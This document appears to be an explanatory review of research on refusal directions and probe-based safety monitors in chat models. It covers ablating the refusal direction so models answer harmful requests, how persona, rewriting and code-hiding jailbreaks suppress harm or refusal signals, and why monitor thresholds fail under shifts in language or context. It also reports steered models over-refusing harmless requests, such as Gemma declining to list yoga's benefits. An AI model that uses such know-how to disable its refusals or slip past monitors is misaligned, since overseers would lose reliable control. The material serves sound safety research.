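# Does the refusal representation in language models shift with context, language and persona?

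## What are a refusal direction and a probe?

Chat models are language models trained to answer requests but refuse harmful ones. As a chat model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which differ systematically between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers can use this difference to find a refusal direction, a direction in the space of activations that controls whether the model refuses. If they remove it, the model stops refusing, and if they add more of it, the model refuses harmless requests too. Researchers can also use the difference to train a probe, a small classifier that doesn't change the model's behaviour but takes its activations as input and outputs a score, here for how likely the request is to be harmful.

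Probes make attractive monitors because they add little computation to what the model already does. But a probe trained on short English requests may not work when users write in Thai, ask the model to play a character, or reach the harmful part forty messages into a chat. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short inputs clearly failed to generalize to very long ones. Their team at Google DeepMind was building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the monitors that Google runs on its Gemini models.

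### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, perhaps 18 in a small model and 80 in a large one. The model keeps one vector for each token, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

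The attention part of each layer also moves information between tokens, but only forwards, so the vector at a given token can draw on that token and everything before it. Only the vector at the end of a request can hold information about the whole request. Anyone who reads or changes activations therefore has to choose a position as well as a layer.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that a model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens. A chat template creates that sequence from the messages by inserting control tokens that mark where each speaker starts and stops. The template usually ends with a few tokens that open the assistant's reply. The last token of the user's text is the instruction-final position, and the template tokens between it and the reply are the post-instruction positions. These template tokens are the same for every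 request, so if the model's activations there differ between two requests, the difference must come from earlier text, including any previous messages in the chat.

### Finding the direction, removing it and adding it

The usual way to find a refusal direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at one layer and one position, averages each set and subtracts:

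$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

In a toy model, the residual stream has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 5) and (1, 7), with mean (3, 6). Two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (−1, 3), with mean (0, 2). The difference in means is **r** = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is **r̂** = (0.6, 0.8).

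Ablation removes an activation's component along that unit vector, by subtracting the projection:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

For the harmful prompt at (5, 5), the component along **r̂** is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along **r̂**. Ablation sets the component to zero, whereas the harmless mean, (0, 2), has a component of 1.6.

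Steering adds the direction instead:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

Here α sets the strength. With α = 1, the harmless prompt at (1, 1) moves to (4, 5), and its component along **r̂** rises from 1.4 to 6.4, well into the range of the harmful prompts. The same shift would move the harmless mean exactly onto the harmful mean.

### The single-direction result

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied these three formulas to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They took harmful instructions from public safety test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used 128 prompts of each kind to compute directions and 32 of each to choose among them.

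There was something to choose from because every layer and every post-instruction position gives its own difference in means. The researchers scored each candidate by how likely the model was to open its reply with a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They kept the candidate whose ablation lowered this likelihood most on harmful prompts, under three conditions:

- Adding the candidate had to make the model favour refusal on harmless prompts.
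- Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, below 0.1).
- It could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might do no more than block particular opening words.

In nine of the 13 models, the selected direction came from the last token before the reply. The layer ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the model.

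They then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could restore it, and gave the models 100 harmful instructions that they had not used to select the direction. The unmodified models had refused nearly all of these instructions. After the ablation, refusals fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. To test the reverse, they added the direction at a single layer, across all tokens, and gave the models 100 harmless instructions. The models refused these. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

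Ablating the refusal direction did little damage to other abilities. When Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 points on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse.

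Two of their results suggest that context matters. The altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of a second set of harmful requests with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a chat) and to 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B hardly changed (79.2% with its prompt and 74.8% without), and the wording of the prompts did not seem to explain the difference between the model families. The second result comes from testing one optimised string on one model, Qwen 1.8B. The string, which was optimised to defeat refusal, lowered the activation's alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high.

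Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof. They named the "refusal direction" for what the vector does and left open what it represents, which could be "harm" or "danger", for example (later researchers did find a separate harmfulness direction). Their prompts were single instructions in English, with no conversation before them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that work on refusal directions had stayed largely within English. The method for finding the direction has not changed much since. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still takes its direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, each a single message under a one-line system prompt.

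A single direction is enough to control safety refusals, but others work too, so "the refusal direction" means one effective choice among several. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested subspaces of one to five dimensions in two models. A single direction could turn safety refusals on and off, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. When the model was instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over hate speech, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two such directions, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular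 ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. After the safety direction was ablated, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the time in the categories unrelated to safety.

### Probes, thresholds and errors

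Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for finding out what each layer of a neural network makes available. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and sums the results:

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

Training picks the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. Some probes read one token position. Others, like the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tried, average the score over all tokens. A monitor flags a request whose score exceeds a threshold and lets the rest through. In the toy model, a probe with **w** = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0 gives the harmful prompts scores of 7 and 6.2 and the harmless ones 1.4 and 1.8, so any threshold between 1.8 and 6.2 separates them.

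In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless ones 5, 2, 1, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 4, the monitor misses the harmful request at 3, so its false negative rate, the share of harmful requests it misses, is 25%. It also flags the harmless request at 5, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 7 removes the false positive, but the monitor then also misses the harmful request at 6, and its false negative rate rises to 50%.

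AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the probe without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in 19 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. The exception is the pair in which the harmful request scores 3 and the harmless one scores 5. If some change in the input lowered all nine scores by 3, the AUROC would still be 0.95 because the order would be the same, but the monitor with its threshold at 4 would miss half the harmful requests instead of a quarter.

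Developers often set the threshold using only harmless traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets it at the 99th percentile of the scores of 10,000 harmless prompts, which fixes the false positive rate at 1% on prompts of that kind. Even 1% is a lot when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the monitor raises about ten false alarms for each harmful request it could catch.

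### Why reading and acting can come apart

In the toy example the refusal direction doubled as the probe's weights. It is natural to expect this in general, since both come from the same harmful and harmless prompts, but the two jobs reward different things. A good probe has to separate individual requests, so it should avoid dimensions in which requests of the same kind vary widely among themselves. The difference in means takes no account of that variation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set out the correction, a classical formula in which Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class:

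$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbf{r}$$

If **r** is still (3, 4), and the activations within each class have a variance of 1 in the first number and 16 in the second, with no correlation, then dividing each entry of **r** by its variance gives **w** = (3, 0.25). The probe now relies almost entirely on the first number and points about 48° away from **r**. If the scores follow bell curves, its AUROC is 0.99, compared with 0.86 for **r**. But pushing the activations along **w** barely changes the second number, where the two averages differ most.

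Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. They tested a series of directions from the corrected direction to the plain difference in means, and compared them at the same level of side effects on unrelated text. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the best probe steered the model only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered about as well. The size of the gap therefore depends on the concept, and they did not test refusal.

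Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme gap between detection and control in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. In the small model Gemma 2-2B, a probe distinguished questions about invented places and people from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1. Yet when they added the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of question, the model declined fewer of the questions about invented things and made up more answers. One of the directions they used for detection was about 83° from a direction that does produce refusals, which they had built from the model's output vocabulary. In another case, though, a single vector both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in formatting marks.

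*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a signal of harm in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a test under attack, the signal detected every harmful prompt with no false alarms. Used as a steering vector at its best settings, it restored 71 to 83% of the refusals of harmful prompts, but the model also refused 40 to 50% of harmless ones.

So a result about one use may not hold for the other. Even if ablating an English refusal direction also stops refusals in Thai, a probe with a threshold set on English data may miss Thai requests. The defence in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a separate vector for each purpose. It checks each prompt once with a linear probe and, if the probe fires, strengthens a refusal direction, computed as a difference in means, for the whole reply.

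## Is recognising harm the same signal as deciding to refuse?

When a disguised request gets past a model's refusals, the disguise may have stopped the model's activations from representing the request as harmful. Or the activations may still represent it as harmful, but the model answers anyway. A monitor that reads a harm signal would catch the request only in the second case, while a monitor that reads a refusal signal could miss it in both. So it matters which signal a test of the effects of language or context measures, since one can change without the other.

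### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that chat models have separate signals for recognising harm and deciding to refuse. Models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing, which suggests that the refusal forms at those tokens, at least in some cases. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token after it, since both can reflect the whole request.

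Models usually refuse harmful requests, so it is hard to tell a signal for harm from a signal for refusal. The model's mistakes help separate them, because it either accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations for these mistakes with two groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. At the instruction-final position, the mistakes grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model accepted was still closer to the harmful group. At the post-instruction position, they grouped by behaviour, so the same request was closer to the harmless group, which the model had also accepted. None of these requests used an attack.

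The harmfulness direction is a difference in means taken at the last token of the instruction, and the refusal direction is one taken at the post-instruction position. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar value, 0.16, in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B.

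The two signals also seem to come from different stages of training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models. Chat training did not systematically improve this separation, but in all 18 pairs it strengthened a push towards refusal words on harmful prompts. This push came mainly from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. In six reasoning models, harmfulness stayed detectable throughout the reasoning, but the push towards refusal remained weak until just before the final answer.

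In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) took successful attacks and replaced small pieces of the activations with pieces from the plain version of the same request until the model refused. The replacements that mattered most were at the tokens of the request in earlier layers, but almost all at punctuation and template tokens in later layers.

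### The reply inversion task

Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so ordinary steering cannot show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse should produce opposite words:

1. They restate a request as something that a user wants to do, such as making a cake.
2. They append the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
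3. They record the answer without steering, which should be "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a harmful request.
4. They steer along one of the two directions and see whether the answer changes.

In normal use, a harmful request leads to words of refusal. Here it leads to a word of agreement, which is why they call the task an inversion. The typical outcomes were:

| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
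|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

In this task, "refusal" means answering "No", and the refusal rate that the researchers plotted is the share of "No" answers. When they discussed the work online, a reader objected that a model that answers "No" has answered the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it, so the result might even undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. One of the researchers replied that the direction is named for its effect, which is to make the model produce whichever words mean refusal in the context, so the effect may be shallower than a decision to decline. The researcher expected that, without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline.

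The reply narrows the claim but does not undermine the separation between recognising harm and deciding to refuse. The harmless row of the table is weak evidence by itself, because a direction with no effect would also leave "No" unchanged. The harmful row is more informative because the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a stronger signal of harm should do.

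The result has not replicated equally well in every model. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the task, adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and initially 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same length, it reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore weaker than the evidence that harmfulness can be read from a model's activations.

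### A guard that reads the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group that the activation at the end of the instruction falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe content. On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly identified 75% of harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Persuasion was one of its best cases, but its performance was comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3's across the different attacks.

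The harm signal also stayed largely the same after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, even though the models' behaviour changed. This suggests that a harm probe could keep working on a model that no longer refuses.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions were more consistent. A harm probe trained only on requests about violence may therefore do worse on fraud, even though the model would refuse both in much the same way. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that in multi-turn attacks too, directions from the instruction-final position generally separated harmful from harmless inputs better than post-instruction ones did.

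### Which signal does an attack suppress?

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals under three types of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. They also computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of replies, to find out what happens once the model has begun to answer. The successful attacks had different profiles:

| Type of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal during the reply |
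|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing, a kind of role-play | Present | Suppressed | Returns strongly |
| Rewriting the request to sound innocent | Suppressed, to below the level of harmless prompts | Present | Returns strongly |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Returns weakly |

The refusal signal also returned strongly in replies to the persona and rewriting attacks, but the model kept answering. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal came too late to change a course the prompt had already set. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that the push towards refusal is concentrated just before the answer starts. However, the reply measurements for each type of attack come from the token where its signal peaked, so they show that the signal returns at some point, but not that it stays high.

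The rewriting attack is hard to explain with any simple account, because the model answered even though the refusal signal was present in the prompt. A high reading on a refusal direction at one layer evidently does not guarantee a refusal. The profiles were also less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B, where persona and rewriting attacks left moderate to high readings of both signals. In Llama, the two directions were closest around the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Across five model families, the separation in the prompt was cleanest in Llama and Gemma.

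If attacks work by separating harm from refusal, a natural defence is to train the model to keep them together. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, does this by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. For a harmful prompt, the main term of the training penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where each *p* is the cosine similarity between the activation and one of the directions, and *m* is the level that both should reach. If *m* were 0.5, a prompt with a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the refusal term. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies whenever either reading rises above zero. The method applies the same penalties during the reply, and further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its output on harmless ones close to the original.

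Across four types of attack, the average success rate fell from 43% to 9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 13% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous (down from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen), and their average scores on general abilities hardly changed. The success rate of attacks that hide the request in code fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen, probably because the training strengthens an existing harm signal and these prompts contain almost none. Someone with access to the weights could undo the defence by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

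### Is refusal one direction or several?

The refusal side of the split may contain several signals. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but adding any of them had similar effects. To find out why, they used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and many other features were specific to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. The directions seem to be different mixtures that include the same core, which would explain why adding any of them makes the model refuse more.

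How many refusals turn into answers when a single direction is ablated depends on the model. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14% of refusals in a mixed test set into answers, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81%. In Qwen 7B, the best single direction reached 74%, close to the 87% for the mixture.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further directions by optimising a vector instead of taking a difference in means. Adding more of the vector had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful prompts while leaving its replies to harmless ones unchanged. They then extended the search to sets of perpendicular vectors whose mixtures also work, provided that no vector has a negative weight. These mixtures form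 a cone. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions may still belong to the same mechanism, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken the model's activation along a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that stayed unaffected when they removed the others, and found several that controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference in means did. However, the researchers acknowledge that they optimised every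 direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced by steering with the difference in means. The search may therefore have favoured variants of one mechanism.

One direction is still enough to control safety refusals, as Arditi and colleagues found, but several routes to refusal complicate monitoring. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings of text to suppress one of the independent directions, and the strings produced harmful answers 36% of the time. A monitor that reads a different refusal direction might detect little of this change.

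### Do the directions track harm or wording?

More basically, these directions may not represent harm at all. Harmful and harmless prompts in the usual datasets also differ in vocabulary and phrasing, and a difference in means captures anything that differs on average.

*The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the refusal direction responds more to register, meaning whether a sentence is a command or a statement, than to harmfulness. Its author wrote 20 sets of four sentences, each with a harmful and a neutral version of a command and of a statement. One harmful command asks for a tutorial on making a bomb, and the neutral version asks for one on making a candle. The author projected all 80 sentences onto a "refusal/compliance direction" in nine models. Partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors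 are set aside, was 0.638 for register and only 0.083 for harmfulness. In 77% of the comparisons, the neutral version scored higher than the harmful one.

The experiment shows that register can strongly affect a projection, but it used a different direction from those described so far. The author took the direction from pairs of stock phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", averaged over all tokens, whereas Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests at chosen positions. The author's direction also behaved almost identically in base models that rarely refuse, which suggests it captures something other than the refusal mechanism that chat training strengthens.

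The author anticipated part of this objection and built a second direction from the differences between harmful and neutral commands. Register still dominated. But this direction was the first principal component of the differences, the line along which they vary most. The standard way to compute it first subtracts the average difference, which is what the pairs have in common. If the author did this, the second direction would have missed a harm signal shared by the pairs.

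Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes trained to detect harmful prompts responded largely to the form of the request. The probes scored at least 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets as the training data, but on harmful prompts from other datasets their accuracy fell below 45% and sometimes to almost zero. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets. The researchers then made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread", and the probes still flagged 63 to 92% of them as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions, most of these false alarms disappeared.

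The near-zero accuracies overstate how much of the harm signal was lost. Each new test set contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, and the probes kept their cut-off from training, so accuracy on harmful prompts would also collapse if a new dataset merely lowered every score. *The Illusion of Intent* avoids this problem by reporting AUROC, which fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. A value that low means the probe nearly always scored harmless prompts above harmful ones.

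The models' own refusals depend less on wording than these probes do. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested two models on harmful prompts with and without typical trigger words. One model refused both kinds equally often, and its harm signal hardly changed. The other refused 66% of the prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without. Alarming words did, however, make both models refuse more harmless prompts. The test varied words but not sentence structure, so it does not show whether register matters.

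Zhao and colleagues' analysis of models' mistakes is also evidence that models represent more than wording. Models often refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words, but at the final token of the instruction, the representations of these requests clustered with those of other harmless requests. Models most likely do represent harm, but a probe can reach high accuracy without using that representation if its training data lets it rely on wording. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training probes on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary, and in a small pilot study this made the probes substantially more reliable on such pairs.

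## What counts as a shift, and how is it measured?

When a request moves into another language or a role-play, its harm score may fall for several reasons, and a developer can repair some of them more easily than others. Three changes matter for a monitor with a fixed probe and a fixed threshold:

- In a rotation, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests turns, so the old probe no longer points straight from one group to the other.
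- In an offset, all scores rise or fall by the same amount.
- In a convergence, the harmful and harmless groups move closer together.

### Rotation, offset and convergence in numbers

Suppose a probe gives harmless requests scores around 0 and harmful ones scores around 4. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags any score above 2. With the same probe and threshold, each change has these effects:

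| Change | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Cosine of old and new directions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 1 | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 35° | 0 | 3.3 | 90% | 2% | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Offset of −3 | −3 | 1 | 16% | almost 0% | 1 | 0.998 |
| Convergence | 0 | 1 | 16% | 2% | 1 | 0.76 |

The rotation row uses a rule that Tsatsos (2026) derives in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. If the two groups form equal, round clouds, turning the direction by an angle θ multiplies the distance between their mean scores by cos θ. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, and 4 × 0.82 is about 3.3. The AUROC values come from the formula for two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means *d* apart:

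$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores, whose difference varies more than either score alone.

The monitor detects 16% of harmful requests after either the offset or the convergence, but recalibration (resetting the threshold with data from the new condition) restores its original performance only after the offset. After the offset, a threshold of −1 catches 98% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones, as before. After the convergence, the same threshold also catches 98% of harmful requests, but it flags 84% of harmless ones. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between the groups, catches 69% of harmful requests and flags 31% of harmless ones.

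An offset can also raise scores. If all scores rose by 3, the monitor would catch nearly every harmful request but also flag 84% of harmless ones.

### What each measure can miss

Cosine similarity between the old and new conditions' difference-in-means vectors detects rotation. It misses an offset, because the subtraction cancels any change the two groups share, and it misses a convergence along the same line, because it doesn't measure the distance between the groups. A frozen threshold, carried over unchanged from the old condition, reveals any change that moves many scores across it, but the error rates alone may not show which change occurred. AUROC falls in a convergence and stays the same in an offset.

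A large rotation can also give the old probe a low AUROC. In the example, a rotation of about 76° would lower the harmful scores to 1 and the AUROC to 0.76, just as the convergence does. Training a new probe in the new condition distinguishes the two cases, because its AUROC would be 0.998 after the rotation but only 0.76 after the convergence.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, in which case AUROC can be a poor guide to detection at a strict threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts at every layer. It had an AUROC of 0.942 on a type of attack that appends a string to the request. If the scores had followed bell curves, the detector would have caught roughly 70% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, but it caught only 11%. When the researchers let the false positive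 rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, it caught all of them, because the scores of the missed attacks were bunched just below the stricter threshold.

None of these measures shows whether the model uses a direction when it refuses. Researchers test this with ablation transfer, in which they compute a refusal direction in one condition, ablate it in another and count how many refusals disappear. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* uses this test to compare languages. An offset need not affect the result, because ablation removes the component along the direction whatever its size.

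Ablation transfer and cosine similarity can disagree. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) transferred refusal directions between 1-billion-parameter models trained with different random seeds. They compared the effect of ablating each transferred direction with the effect of ablating the model's own. For example, if ablating a model's own direction raises the share of harmful requests it answers from 25% to 95%, and ablating a transferred one raises it from 25% to 60%, the relative effect is 0.5.

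Borrowed directions were nearly perpendicular to the model's own and had almost no effect. After the researchers rotated them with a map between the two models' activations, the average relative effect was 0.90. But closer alignment did not mean a larger effect. In three models, rotated directions with a cosine of about 0.5 to the closest of the model's own candidate directions had relative effects of 0.90 to 1.20, while in three others, directions with a cosine above 0.9 had relative effects of only 0.59 to 0.79. The high values at a cosine of 0.5 may reflect a ceiling, since the models' own directions already removed most refusals, but a ceiling doesn't explain the low values at cosines above 0.9.

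### Does a rotated direction still work?

Tsatsos's study measured rotation between models, not between contexts, but it directly tests whether a probe fails when the angle is large. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

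The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, a safe question about how to kill a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about how to kill a person. Tsatsos used no chat template, averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, and tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

Distillation rotated the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts by 30° to 35°, and chat training rotated it by 17° to 34°. The probes' AUROC hardly changed, starting at 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changing by −0.011 to +0.027 on the distilled and chat-trained models. On a second set of prompts, from the benchmark OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

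Under the cosine rule, the old probes should have kept 82 to 86% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved on the distilled models. They kept 88 to 98%, probably because part of the rotation went into dimensions that the probes barely use. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the harm signal had not moved unusually far. A cosine of 0.82 between two conditions is therefore weak evidence that a probe will fail, and it means little without control directions for comparison.

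Tsatsos also tested whether the probes did better than keyword matching. The probes detected more than wording, but how much more depended on the test set. The best text-only classifier, based on short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead was 0.20 in one model but only 0.03 in another.

The thresholds did not carry over to OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. At their default threshold, the base models' probes caught 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts, but they also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmful-sounding prompts that the benchmark labels harmless. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

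Whether recalibration would help depends on which harmless prompts a monitor has to let through. The probes ranked toxic prompts above ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998, so a new threshold would correct most of the errors. The AUROC was only 0.669 to 0.840 when the harmless prompts sounded harmful, and any threshold would then make many errors.

### Which group moved?

The choice of harmless prompts can by itself make harmless and harmful scores converge. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of a linear probe to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. The same threshold flagged 12 to 20% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. An upward offset could also produce this increase. When they reset the threshold on real users' prompts, the probe's average detection rate across 12 types of attack fell from 95% to 71% in Llama 2 and from 77%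 to 40% in Vicuna. The attacks were the same throughout, so detection fell because the real users' prompts scored closer to the attacks than the curated instructions did.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that distinguishes an offset, which moves the scores of harmful and harmless requests equally, from a convergence, which brings them closer together. The researchers scored 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each with and without a wrapper (text placed around the unchanged request). They computed the scores, which ran from 0 to 1, from the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B. Their estimates imply that the wrappers lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of harmless ones by about 0.03. The AUROC, which measures how well the score separates the two groups, fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

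Luo and colleagues found that thresholds became unreliable before the ranking did across other changes to the input, including paraphrase, translation and encoding. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, where they used a difference in means for a different task, detecting violations of written rules and unsafe content. The direction's average AUROC was 0.73 on sources left out when computing it, compared with 0.85 for directions computed from the same source, but the threshold had to be reset for each domain.

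### What can look like a shift?

A change of language or context usually changes other properties of the prompt too, and any of them can move the score.

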